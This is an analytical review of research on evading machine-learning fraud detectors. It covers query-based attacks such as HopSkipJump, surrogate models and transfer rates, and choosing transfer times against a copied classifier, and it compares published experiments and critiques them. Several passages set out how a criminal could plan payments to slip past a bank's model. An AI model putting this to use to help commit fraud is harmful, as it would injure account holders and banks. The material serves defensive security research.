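HopSkipJump works better than its theory suggests because it only uses which side of the boundary a point is on. If the boundary near *x* is a single threshold at 100 euros, random steps that lower the amount pass and steps that raise it fail, so the average points towards lower amounts. At the corners of the boundary, where several thresholds meet, the average mixes directions and the published guarantees no longer hold.

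The OPT attack handles models with stepped scores more thoroughly. It uses the distance from the target to the boundary in a given direction instead of the score, and this distance usually varies gradually even when the score doesn't.

For example, a tree might flag payments above 100 euros made before 18:00, and the target might be a payment of 120 euros at 14:00. If 10 euros and one hour each count as one unit, a thief reaches the boundary after 2 units by cutting only the amount, or after 4 by only delaying the payment. If the thief mostly cuts the amount but also delays by a tenth as many units, the distance is about 2.01 units. The thief can tell from the difference between 2.01 and 2 that cutting only the amount is the shorter way out, even though a tiny change to either the amount or the time would leave the score unchanged.

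However, OPT needs a separate search to find each of those distances, and in the table above it uses more than five times as many cards as HopSkipJump. It suits an attacker who faces a tree-based classifier and can query it for free.

Many payment features also take only separate values, such as whole cents or merchant categories. Debenedetti and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with the commercial image detector, which accepts only whole pixel values. They had to search in coarser steps, and the attack then needed larger changes to the images. A merchant's country can't be changed by a small amount, so an attacker has no way to estimate a slope for that feature.

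### Random payments did better

Under fraud conditions, random payments beat every established attack that Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tried. They concluded that running existing adversarial attacks is not a viable way to test a fraud detector's security.

The result is a ranking, so it doesn't establish that random payments are a serious threat. *FRAUD-RLA*, a later paper by the same researchers, uses a version of random sampling as a baseline. This baseline draws each controllable feature evenly from a range fitted to 1,000 observed payments. Against a random forest on synthetic card data, 68% of these payments passed when the attacker controlled every feature, and 26% passed when the attacker could see neither the card's nor the terminal's aggregated features.

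Successes per card may explain the ranking. When the attacker controls every feature, which a boundary search needs to work as designed, random sampling yields about 2.1 successes per card (0.68/0.32). HopSkipJump yields about 0.85 at the flagged share that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on images. When the history is hidden, random sampling drops to about 0.35 successes per card. A boundary search would suffer too, because the classifier's answers would come from a different boundary each time. Random sampling doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the classifier's answers.

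Lunghi's 2025 thesis reports a similar outcome for some of the most common attacks, and attributes this to a mismatch between fraud detection and the threat models the attacks were designed for. The direct evidence against query-based attacks on card payments therefore comes mostly from one research group. The experiments in *FRAUD-RLA* don't add to it because their baselines are all forms of mimicry. In January 2026, a book chapter by Lunghi and colleagues still described the use of image-based attacks in security applications as unclear.

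Other researchers could easily miss the baseline that won. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, including fraud detectors, but leaves out methods that rely on random perturbations without a principled formulation. Its definition of an efficient attack covers computing time, memory and the number of queries, but doesn't distinguish queries that pass from queries that the system flags. By that measure, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries look like a large improvement on Boundary Attack's 4,555, although a thief using HopSkipJump would still lose 953 cards.

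### Spotting the queries

A defender can also detect an attacker's search from the pattern of queries. HopSkipJump's random steps produce a hundred or more nearly identical inputs in a row, and its designers expected that a system might treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two detectors that monitor sequences of a user's queries. They did not design their low-flag attacks to evade such detectors, and taking thousands of tiny steps towards a target would presumably make the pattern more obvious.

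An attacker can make only a short sequence of payment attempts on any one card before the bank blocks it, so the bank would have to connect attempts across cards, for instance through the terminal. A shop that suddenly takes dozens of payments on unfamiliar cards, about half of which the bank declines, would stand out in the terminal's aggregated features. Matching amounts alone would be weaker evidence than nearly identical photographs, because honest users rarely send such photographs by chance, while hundreds of customers may pay the same price for the same product on the same day.

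### Where querying could still work

Query-based attacks are much more dangerous when the attacker loses nothing from a declined attempt and knows the whole input. Loan applications come close to this. On the 1,000 German loan applications described earlier, Cartella and colleagues got a 100% success rate with their adapted versions of ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, without using unrealistic values or changing fields that an applicant can't edit. They could query their model as often as they liked. A real applicant has far fewer tries, but knows every field on the form and doesn't use up a stolen card with each rejection.

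In card payments, an attacker with enough cards could get around some of the obstacles. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues described a brute-force attack in which a fraudster compromises a number of cards, makes many payments to learn which ones the model classifies as genuine, and accepts that the bank will block some of the cards. They thought this might defeat a detector that is not state of the art. The small search above would take around 49 cards, which a well-supplied gang could manage. It is less certain that the result would carry over to the next card, though a method that pools what it learns across cards has a better chance of that than a fresh search for each payment.

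A leaked risk score would help the attacker more than the approval or decline that a card thief sees. If a payment processor shows merchants a score for each transaction, a criminal could see it by opening a merchant account. Rounding the score would hide the effects of the small changes that ZOO makes, but not those of the larger changes made by a random search. The criminal would still be paying with real cards, so the cost of declined payments would remain.

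A free test channel removes that cost as well. It could be a developer sandbox that runs the live model, or a check that scores a proposed payment without making it. Thieves who make tiny payments to see whether a stolen card works learn little about the classifier. An attacker with a free test channel could use every method in this section as designed. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote their paper, and at that rate the full budget of 25,000 queries would take about 14 minutes.

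## Do attacks built on a copy of the classifier work on the original?

An attacker with no free way to test payments can train a surrogate of the bank's classifier and test them on that. The bank never sees these tests, and the attacker uses up cards only on transactions the surrogate has already accepted. The attack works only if those transactions also get past the bank's own model. Transfer rates in the fraud tests compared below range from 9% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers counted successes and how much they let the attacker know.

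### Building a surrogate

The method has five steps:

1. The attacker collects records of transactions.
2. The attacker labels them as genuine or fraudulent. The labels can come from the target's own answers, from a leak that includes the bank's verdicts, or from semi-supervised learning, in which a model extends a few known labels to many unlabelled records.
3. The attacker trains a classifier on the labelled records.
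4. The attacker takes a planned fraud that this surrogate flags and changes it until the surrogate accepts it.
5. The attacker submits the result to the real system.

The attacker owns the surrogate, so in the fourth step they can use white-box methods, which need the model's gradient. Only the surrogate needs a gradient, so the target can be a decision tree (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

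Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got their labels from the target. It was a neural network for reading handwritten digits on the online service MetaMind, which returned only the digit it had chosen. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them, and trained a small network on the answers. From each image *x* they then made a new one:

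*x* + λ · sgn(*J*(*x*))

Here *J*(*x*) lists how fast the surrogate's score for MetaMind's chosen digit changes with each pixel, sgn keeps only the signs, and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. In each round, MetaMind labelled the new images and the researchers retrained the surrogate on the larger set. The set doubled each round, so six rounds gave 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 images. When the researchers used random noise to choose queries instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

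The finished surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, but 78.72% of the altered images that the researchers built with it fooled MetaMind's network. Another surrogate, which started from 150 images in a public test set, classified 81.20% correctly, and 84.24% of its altered images fooled the network. An inaccurate surrogate can therefore still be useful to an attacker, who only needs its decision boundary to be roughly where the original's is.

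A card thief would have to make 6,400 payments to get 6,400 labels. Papernot and colleagues reduced the number by doubling the training set only for the first σ rounds and then adding a fixed number κ of images per round. This takes *n* · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries for *n* starting images and ρ rounds in total. Starting with 100 images, three doublings and three rounds of 400 take 2,000 queries. If the bank flagged half of them, the attacker would lose 1,000 cards. The attacker could reuse the surrogate for every later fraud, whereas a boundary search starts again with each card. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used the same method to reduce queries for surrogates that use logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability.

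The larger obstacle is that the method slightly changes every input value, and a thief can't set aggregated features. Researchers who test surrogate attacks on fraud data therefore usually give the attacker a set of existing records.

### Why fooling one model can fool another

Papernot and colleagues attributed transfer to similar decision boundaries and found that the surrogate's gradients correlated with the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues worked out the relationship more exactly in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018).

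They start from the loss, a measure of how wrong a model is about an input. For a fraud, the loss rises as the fraud score falls. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and *g* the gradient of the target's. If the attacker can change the input by a distance of at most ε, the best small step against the surrogate has length ε and points along ĝ. It raises the target's loss by about

ε · (ĝ · *g*)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖*g*‖ · *R*

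where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the target's gradient and *R* is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target would step along *g* and gain ε · ‖*g*‖, so *R* is the share of that gain that survives the transfer. Suppose the target reacts only to a payment's distance from the card's mean, while the surrogate reacts equally to that distance and to the day's payment count. The angle is 45 degrees, *R* is 0.71, and the step does 71% as much damage as a direct attack of the same size.

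The attacker cannot influence ‖*g*‖. It tends to be smaller in models whose developers penalised complexity during training, which makes those models harder to fool with any kind of attack.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If training on a different sample would change the surrogate a lot, the attacker may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Simpler surrogates vary less and usually transfer better, which helps an attacker who has few records to train on.

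They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target. However, they assumed that the attacker knows which features the target uses. That is a reasonable assumption for images, where the features are the pixels, but a bank's aggregated features are much harder to guess.

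Attacks also transfer better when they go well past the surrogate's boundary, but a thief usually has to take less money to get that far.

### From neural networks to trees

The formula doesn't work for random forests and gradient-boosted trees, because their scores are flat between cut points, which makes *g* zero almost everywhere. A large enough step may still cross a cut point, but the attacker can't use the surrogate's gradient to find one.

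The card from the earlier examples shows the difficulty. It has spent 55 euros in the past 24 hours and its mean payment is 30 euros. Suppose the thief's surrogate flags a payment when

(24-hour total)/200 + (distance from the mean)/100

exceeds 1.5. A payment of 120 euros gives 175/200 + 90/100 = 1.775, so the surrogate flags it. Cutting the payment to 100 euros gives 1.475, and it passes.

Suppose the bank uses three trees and takes a majority vote. One flags totals above 150 euros, one flags distances above 60 euros, and one flags counts above four payments a day. At 100 euros, the total is 155 and the distance is 70, so two of the three trees still vote for fraud. Reducing the payment to 100 euros got it past the surrogate, which adds its features together, but didn't change any tree's vote. A payment of 90 euros would pass both models, so a sufficient margin here costs the thief another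 10 euros.

Attacks sometimes transfer very well from neural networks to trees. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on three datasets, keeping the altered records within the constraints that link features to each other, and tried each set of altered records on all the other models. One dataset holds accepted and rejected loan requests, with 28 features. The table shows the share of records in the attacked class that two tree models still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

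| Model the attack was built on | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| VIME (neural network) | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| RLN (neural network) | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 28.1% | 24.2% |
| STG (neural network) | 55.4% | 58.5% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% |

Attacks built on VIME hurt the random forest more than attacks built on the forest itself. This may be because a forest has no gradient to follow, so the researchers could use only the slower, search-based half of their attack. STG was a poor surrogate, probably because it was itself hard to fool. On a second dataset, of phishing websites, the random forest scored 95.9% without an attack and at least 76% under every attack built on a neural network.

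The choice of dataset and surrogate therefore matters at least as much as the difference between networks and trees. This is a problem for an attacker because the five networks in the table range from nearly useless to highly effective, and the attacker can only find out which ones work by submitting transactions to the target.

### What happened on fraud data

Carminati and colleagues ran one of the earliest of these tests in 2020, when they tried standard gradient attacks as part of a study of bank transfers. The surrogate was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and a random forest represented the bank's classifier. They trained both on the same transfers with the same features, and let the attacker edit the aggregated features directly.

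Two of the three attacks, a simple gradient method and one that repeatedly changes the most influential feature, fooled the network almost every time. Only 16.1% of the altered frauds from either method fooled the forest. The third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that works. It seldom fooled even the network, and 9.3% of its altered frauds fooled the forest.

These figures may slightly understate the attack's success. The altered frauds came from the data used to train both models, so the forest had already been trained on the originals with their labels.

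In 2021, Cartella and colleagues reported a 100% success rate for attacks that queried their own XGBoost model directly. Before they gave the algorithms the model's real threshold of 0.192, the success rate was 0%, because the algorithms stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a rejection into an acceptance.

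The researchers tested transfer on a production system, which accepted 6 of 44 altered frauds, or 13.6%. The system gave 35 of the 44 a lower score than the original fraud, so most of the changes helped but were too small. The researchers planned to aim for a lower threshold next time, which would add a margin. With only 44 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. If the same rate held for card payments, the thief would lose about six cards for each success.

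*Black Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud* (2021) used no surrogate. It applied fixed mathematical operations to the features to find which classifiers and columns were most sensitive.

A more recent study reports a much higher rate of transfer. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. To alter the frauds they used the fast gradient sign method:

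*x** = *x* + ε · sgn(∇*J*)

Here ∇*J* is the gradient of the loss and ε was 2.2. In a logistic regression, the gradient points the same way for every fraud, so the method adds the same shift to each one. The share of frauds that the logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled it, 34 (94%, as the paper reports) also fooled the random forest.

That rate excludes the frauds that failed against the surrogate. The test data held about 98 frauds, and the logistic regression originally caught about 90 of them, so the 34 successes are about 38% of the frauds attacked. The rates of Carminati and colleagues include every altered fraud, so 38% is the fairer figure to compare with them.

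| Test | Surrogate | Target | Fooled surrogate | Fooled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues, gradient method | Neural network | Random forest | 99.3% | 16.1% |
| Carminati and colleagues, most influential feature | Neural network | Random forest | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| Carminati and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack | Neural network | Random forest | 12% | 9.3% |
| Cartella and colleagues, production system | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not reported | 13.6% |
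| Fok and colleagues | Logistic regression | Random forest | About 40% | About 38% |

One result in *Foe for Fraud* suggests a flaw in the attack. The catch rate stayed at 56% however large the researchers made the shift, ε. In a logistic regression, a larger shift always lowers the score further, so the catch rate should have kept falling towards zero. Rounding may be the cause. When the model scores a fraud at almost exactly 1, the computed gradient can round to zero, and the attack then leaves that fraud unchanged. If so, an attack without this flaw would have fooled the logistic regression far more often. It's unclear how many of those extra successes would have transferred.

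A thief also has no way to make these changes. To protect confidentiality, the publishers of the data replaced most of the columns with principal components, each a weighted mix of the original features. In one successful example, the attack cut the amount by €2.20 and moved each of the 28 components by 2.2 units, one of them from −0.15 to −2.35. Nobody can set a principal component directly, and there may be no real payment that produces those 28 values together.

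*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, cites the 94% as a reason to doubt that combining different kinds of model protects a bank. The experiment is weak evidence for that doubt because Fok and colleagues trained both models on the same data, which they suggest is one reason the attack transferred so well. Carminati and colleagues also trained both models on the same data, and Cartella and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the training set.

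*AdvBench*, Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis, tested attacks on bank data against five types of model, varying how much the attacker knew. The simulated bank retrained its models every two weeks. Some attacks followed the surrogate's gradient, and others used only its decisions. The gradient attacks stole far less money, except when the attacker knew everything about the bank's system. Biarese attributes the gap to less precise surrogates. Gradient attacks need a surrogate with a usable gradient, which rules out tree models, while a decision-based search can use whatever model fits the data best.

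### Where would the attacker get the data?

The main objection to surrogate attacks is that labelled fraud data are the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Even banks are short of them, and an outsider would have fewer. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Semi-supervised Credit Card Fraud Detection via Attribute-Driven Graph Representation* that labelled records are usually a small proportion of billions of real transactions.

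A thief can train a surrogate on the public dataset of 2013 card payments, which labels all 492 frauds, but can't use it to score a planned payment. The surrogate's inputs include 28 principal components, which the thief can't compute because the publishers withheld the original features.

To train a surrogate, an attacker needs past payments with their outcomes, and enough payments per customer to compute aggregated features, so a leaked list of card numbers is no help. Carminati and colleagues assume their black-box attacker has a leak of such payment records or another bank's records, but both of their datasets came from the same bank in different periods, and they leave tests across banks to future work. Attacks on one bank using a surrogate trained on another bank's customers are therefore largely untested.

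Semi-supervised learning reduces the number of labels an attacker needs. In its simplest form, the attacker trains a model on a few labelled records, has it label the unlabelled records it is most confident about, adds those to the training set and repeats. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (2023) combines semi-supervised learning with a transfer attack. On two real datasets, six supervised models, which are trained on labelled payments, largely lost their ability to identify fraud. Two unsupervised models, which look for unusual payments without using labels, were less affected. This is probably because the surrogate learns to separate known frauds from genuine payments, which an unsupervised model never learns to do. The surrogate can classify an altered fraud as genuine even when the payment still looks unusual.

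An attacker can also make up the frauds. Carminati and colleagues did this because their bank had removed all frauds from its data. Working with banking experts, they chose a total amount, a number of transfers and a duration for each attack, such as €10,000 in 24 transfers over a day. A criminal with a sample of genuine payments could do the same, and would know better than most researchers what their own frauds look like. These experiments can't show how well this would work against a real bank, because the simulated bank also learned from invented frauds of the same kind, while a real bank learns from the frauds of many criminals.

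So a lack of labels would slow an attacker down without necessarily stopping them. The match between the attacker's data and the bank's may matter more, and Djilani and colleagues measured its effect on the loan data. Their targets included TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model, which is a network that its developers train in advance on synthetic tables and that then classifies new records by comparing them with labelled examples. The target used up to 10,000 examples and correctly classified 59.6% of the attacked class without an attack. The surrogate was the same model with different examples:

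- With exactly the same examples, which makes the surrogate an identical copy, the attack cut the target's figure to 9.2%.
- With 10,000 examples from the same source, it cut the figure to 32.6%.
- With a tenth of the target's own examples, it cut the figure to 46.0%.

An attacker with a fresh sample therefore had a little over half the effect of one with an exact copy, and an attacker with a tenth of the examples had about a quarter. The differences were much smaller on a third dataset, of hospital patients, where the figure fell from 70.5% to 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%. All of these attackers also had the right type of model and the right features.

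Tabular foundation models make surrogates easier to build, since the attacker doesn't have to train anything and may need only about a thousand labelled records. But the attacker still has to know a card's history to score a planned payment with a surrogate that uses the card's mean or 24-hour total. The studies in this section mostly avoided that problem by editing the features directly.

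## Can a copied classifier be used to plan real transactions?

In Carminati and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker has to find payments that the victim's account could really make, a problem that feature editing avoids. The attacker draws up candidate payments rather than changing aggregated features directly, works out the features the bank would compute for each one, and submits only those that a surrogate accepts. The surrogate only filters payments, so it doesn't need a gradient.

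### Choosing payments instead of editing features

A criminal who controls someone's online banking can choose little about a transfer except its amount and time. The receiving account belongs to a money mule, someone who passes on stolen money, and is new to the victim. The internet address depends on how the criminal connects. In this experiment a spending plan fixes the amount in advance, so the attacker mainly searches over times. Most aggregated features change only when an earlier payment enters or leaves a time window, so the attacker needs to check only a limited number of times.

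The card from the earlier examples, with 25 euros spent yesterday at 18:00 and 30 euros today at 09:00, shows the principle. The invented surrogate from the previous section flags a payment when (24-hour total)/200 + (distance from the mean)/100 exceeds 1.5. Suppose the thief wants 115 euros:

| Candidate time | 24-hour total | Distance from mean | Surrogate's sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
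| Today, 14:00 | €170 | €85 | 1.70 | Discard |
| Today, 20:00 | €145 | €85 | 1.575 | Discard |
| Tomorrow, 10:00 | €115 | €85 | 1.425 | Submit |

Every row describes a payment that someone could make, so its features agree with each other automatically.

The drawback is that the attacker can't make every planned payment. If the surrogate rejects a payment at every available time, the attacker drops it. Carminati and colleagues use "injection rate" for the share of planned payments that the surrogate accepts, which was between 50% and 71% in their black-box tests.

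### What the attacker needs

The attack rests on three assumptions:

- The attacker has a set of bank transactions on which to train the surrogate.
- The attacker can see the victim's recent payments, the money available and any new payments the victim makes during the attack. One month of history is enough.
- The attacker can make payments from the victim's account.

Carminati and colleagues consider the dataset the hardest to get, since malware on the victim's device could supply the other two. One month gives little data for most customers, with a median of only 11 transactions.

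Someone with only a stolen card number fails the second assumption, so the experiment describes online account takeover much better than ordinary card theft.

### The experiment

The researchers had two real datasets from one banking group. The older one has 548,833 transactions from 53,243 customers in 2012–13, and the newer one has 470,801 transactions from 58,481 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The researchers' synthetic frauds made up about 1% of the total.

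The researchers trained six detectors on the newer data up to January and attacked them in February. Five were a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, a logistic regression and an active learning system, which combines a search for unusual payments with a random forest trained on analysts' verdicts. The sixth was Banksealer, the system the bank ran, which builds a profile of each customer and ranks payments by risk. Each detector flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores.

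There were four versions of the attacker. Three were the black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers described earlier, and the black-box and grey-box ones trained a random forest on the 2012–13 data. The fourth, "black-box with data", had the detector's training data but didn't know the detector's features.

Each version followed three spending plans, and each plan contained 1,600 frauds:

- 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 victims;
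- 10 payments of €10,000 from each of 160 victims;
- 5 payments of €15,000 from each of 320 victims.

The researchers picked the victims at random from customers with at least five transactions and averaged the results over ten runs.

### What passed, and what would have passed anyway

The table gives the black-box results. The second column shows the share of ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed when not under attack, which is 100% minus its recall (the share it caught).

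| Detector | Frauds missed without the attack | Evasion rate with 20, 10 and 5 payments per victim | Victims with a fraud caught, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
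| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

The random forest gives the clearest evidence that the attack works. It caught 96.2% of ordinary synthetic frauds but only about 40% of the planned ones. Detection rates fell even more for XGBoost and the neural network. The logistic regression looks very weak under attack, but it already missed more than half of the frauds without one.

Banksealer's results are almost no evidence of how well the attack works. It caught 11.5% of ordinary synthetic frauds, and in two of the three plans it caught a larger share of the planned ones. The researchers couldn't tune it as they tuned the other systems, and they kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who tended to distrust only payments from abroad, whereas the attacker in this experiment connects from a domestic address. Carminati and colleagues conclude from Banksealer's results that current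 systems are not ready for "smart" attackers, but Banksealer also missed 88.5% of the ordinary frauds.

The two sets of figures at least use the same rule for raising alerts. Recall divided by precision (the share of alerts that are real frauds) gives the number of alerts per fraud, which is about 1.36 for all six detectors. Each detector therefore flagged the same number of payments in the test without an attack, which fits the 1% rule.

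The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 1% limit was probably tighter during the attack. The newer dataset averages about 94,000 transactions a month, so the limit would allow about 950 alerts in a typical month. In the plan with five payments per victim, the attacker submitted about 1,115 frauds to most of the detectors. Even a perfect detector would have let about 160 of them (15%) through.

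Second, the planned frauds differ from the ordinary ones in amount and number as well as timing. The comparison lacks a control in which an attacker makes the same payments at arbitrary times, without a surrogate. If half of those payments also got past the random forest, the surrogate would have contributed little to the attack's success. The black-box surrogate rejected about 30% of the planned payments of €15,000, and nobody knows how many of those would have got past the random forest.

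The filter also makes the evasion rate look better, because the rate counts only submitted payments. At a 62% evasion rate, about 690 of the 1,600 payments in that plan would pass, or 43%. That is still well above the 16.1% that got past a random forest when the same researchers edited the features directly.

### Catching payments and catching victims

The random forest let most payments through and still caught at least one fraud against most victims. In the plan with five payments per victim, about 1,115 submitted frauds went to 320 victims, or 3.5 each. If each passed with probability 0.62, independently of the others, the share of victims with at least one fraud caught would be

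1 − 0.62^3.5 ≈ 0.81

The detector reportedly caught at least one fraudulent payment from 68% of victims and none from the other 32%. If detections were independent, only 19% of victims would have had no fraud caught. Detections were correlated, with several payments caught from some victims and none from others. For the neural network in the plan with 20 payments per victim, the same calculation gives 85% of victims with at least one fraud caught, but the reported figure is 44%.

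The pattern is clearest with Banksealer. The evasion rate is an average over victims, so in the plan with 20 payments per victim, Banksealer caught 5% of a victim's frauds on average. Only 6% of victims had any fraud caught, so for those victims it must have caught an average of about 83% of the fraudulent payments (5/6).

Fraud is probably harder to detect on some customers' accounts than on others. A large transfer to a new account, for example, stands out less for someone who often makes them. Part of the gap may also come from the surrogate, which accepted more payments for some victims than for others. In an extreme case, if 70% of victims received all five payments and the rest none, only 64% of victims would have had a fraud caught if detections were independent. The published averages can't separate the two causes.

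Correlation helps the attacker in one respect. At the same evasion rate, more accounts lose the full amount without raising an alarm, and the losses from detection fall on fewer accounts. *FRAUDability* (2023) uses adversarial machine learning to estimate how susceptible individual users are to fraud, which could help a bank find the accounts that need extra checks. An attacker who could make the same estimate would target the most susceptible users.

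Even with a copied classifier, the attack is risky for the criminal. If the victims are independent, a 32% chance of emptying one account unnoticed falls to about 3% for three accounts in a row (0.32³). If several victims' money goes to the same mule, one caught payment could also expose the rest. Carminati and colleagues call the method very inconvenient for a real criminal facing a random forest.

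Fewer, larger payments worked better for the attacker against most detectors, since each extra payment is another chance of detection. The active learning system caught at least one fraudulent payment for every victim under the 20-payment plan, but for only 36% of victims under the five-payment plan.

The reported amounts of money don't quite match the reported evasion rates. The black-box attacker got €8.08 million past the random forest in payments of €15,000. That is about 539 payments, or 48% of those submitted, but the reported evasion rate is 62%. For the active learning system with 20 payments per victim, the amount works out to a rate of 15%, but the reported rate is 54%.

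There are two possible explanations. The rate may be an average over victims, which gives a customer with one submitted payment as much weight as a customer with twenty. That would make the rate too high if the detector caught a larger share of the longer series. Or the researchers may have stopped counting money once the detector caught a victim's first fraud. Their formula supports the first explanation, but their statement that the money depends on the attack detection rate supports the second. A bank estimating losses should use the money figures, since they are lower under either explanation.

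### Does it help to know more about the bank?

Extra knowledge made little difference until it was complete. The table shows the range of evasion rates across the three plans for two of the detectors.

| Attacker's knowledge | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 60–63% | 85–89% |
| Black-box with the bank's data | 57–59% | 87–89% |
| Grey-box | 52–65% | 85–93% |
| White-box | 100% | 100% |

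An attacker who had the bank's own training data did slightly worse against the random forest than a black-box attacker with records from two years earlier. One likely reason is that the older records came from the same bank, so the black-box attacker already knew how its customers behave. An attacker with another bank's records might gain much more from either dataset.

The white-box score is perfect almost by definition, because the surrogate is the detector and so accepts the same payments. The only complication is that the bank's cut-off depends on all the other payments that month. The researchers handled this by setting a strict threshold, which made the surrogate reject more payments. Against the random forest, with five payments per victim, the white-box attacker submitted only 32% of the planned payments, and the detector caught none of those submitted. The attacker took €7.7 million,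 slightly less than the black-box attacker's €8.1 million. With 20 payments per victim, the white-box attacker took more than the black-box attacker, €1.58 million against €0.65 million.

A bank therefore shouldn't expect to stop this attack by keeping its features secret. Choosing a better model helped much more. The black-box attacker with five payments per victim took €16.2 million against the logistic regression, twice as much as against the random forest.

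### Later work by the same group

Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), changed how the attacker picks payments. The attacker uses simple rules to choose an amount and a time that fit the victim's habits, then lowers the amount and tries again if the surrogate rejects the payment. Their simulated bank puts an account on hold as soon as it catches a fraud. The detectors caught attackers with limited knowledge between 55% and 91% of the time. The average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy. The detectors also retrained on the frauds they had missed, which helps the attacker in later weeks.

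In a thesis from the same line of work, Biarese adapted five algorithms to bank transfers. Four follow the surrogate's gradient. The fifth, ESPA, evolves a population of small neural networks that propose changes to a payment, keeping those whose changes work best. When the surrogate rejects a payment, the algorithm may change only its amount and the time since the customer's last payment. The program then rebuilds the raw payment and recomputes every aggregated feature, so the result stays feasible. Biarese compared the five with the rule-based method and with versions of ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump that run against the surrogate instead of the bank.

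The elaborate algorithms showed no clear advantage in the comparison. The rule-based method took the most money in six of the 15 black-box combinations of detector and spending strategy, more often than any other method. This suggests that a good surrogate and the victim's history matter more than the algorithm that adjusts the payment.

The detectors also rank in the opposite order in the thesis. The next table shows results for the rule-based attack under the most cautious strategy. The black-box detectors included a support vector machine, another model that adds up weighted features.

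| Detector | Frauds missed without the attack | Genuine payments flagged | Evasion rate | Victims with a fraud caught | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 32.5% | 0.11% | 94% | 19% | €3.01 million |
| XGBoost | 30.2% | 0.15% | 87% | 51% | €2.08 million |
| Logistic regression | 41.5% | 3.18% | 68% | 63% | €0.73 million |
| Support vector machine | 36.7% | 3.55% | 85% | 74% | €0.59 million |
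| Neural network | 20.3% | 1.53% | 42% | 100% | €0.14 million |

The random forest was the strongest detector overall in 2020 and the weakest in the thesis, although the transactions come from the same bank. The main reason is probably that the number of alerts differed. In 2020 every detector flagged the same 1% of payments, while in the thesis each had its own threshold. The neural network flagged about 14 times as many genuine payments as the random forest, and it caught a fraud against every victim. Flagging more payments isn't enough by itself, because the logistic regression and the support vector machine flagged even more genuine payments and stopped less fraud. A bank would need to compare the models at the same number of alerts before concluding from either study that one type is safer.

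The gradient attacks stole less because their surrogate was weaker, but they were also much harder to catch. The neural network that Biarese trained for them wrongly rejected 1.78% of genuine payments, against 0.13% for the XGBoost surrogate that the other methods used. It also rejected most of the planned frauds. Under the cautious strategy, the fast gradient sign method submitted 29% of its planned payments to the random forest. All of them passed, but they stole only €0.23 million, compared with €3.01 million for the rule-based attack. An attacker can therefore make the surrogate stricter to lower the risk of being caught, at the expense of stealing less.

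Knowing the bank's features helped the gradient attacks in the thesis. Against the logistic regression, the amount stolen using the fast gradient sign method and the cautious strategy rose from about €12,000 to €416,000. However, the grey-box attacker, who knew the features, also used a looser threshold than the black-box attacker (0.425 instead of 0.35), so some of the increase may come from submitting riskier payments.

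### How far the results apply

All of these experiments use one bank's customers, so they don't show how well a surrogate built on another bank's data would work.

The 2020 experiment used only synthetic frauds, and the simulated bank learned from the same invented schemes as the attacker. The later studies were slightly better because they added 627 real fraudulent transfers to the newer dataset, but most of their frauds were still synthetic.

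The researchers also trained each 2020 detector only once before attacking it for a month, whereas the bank in the payment system described earlier updates its classifier daily. Carminati and colleagues accept that their setup may understate how well real systems work, because banks have more data and retrain regularly.

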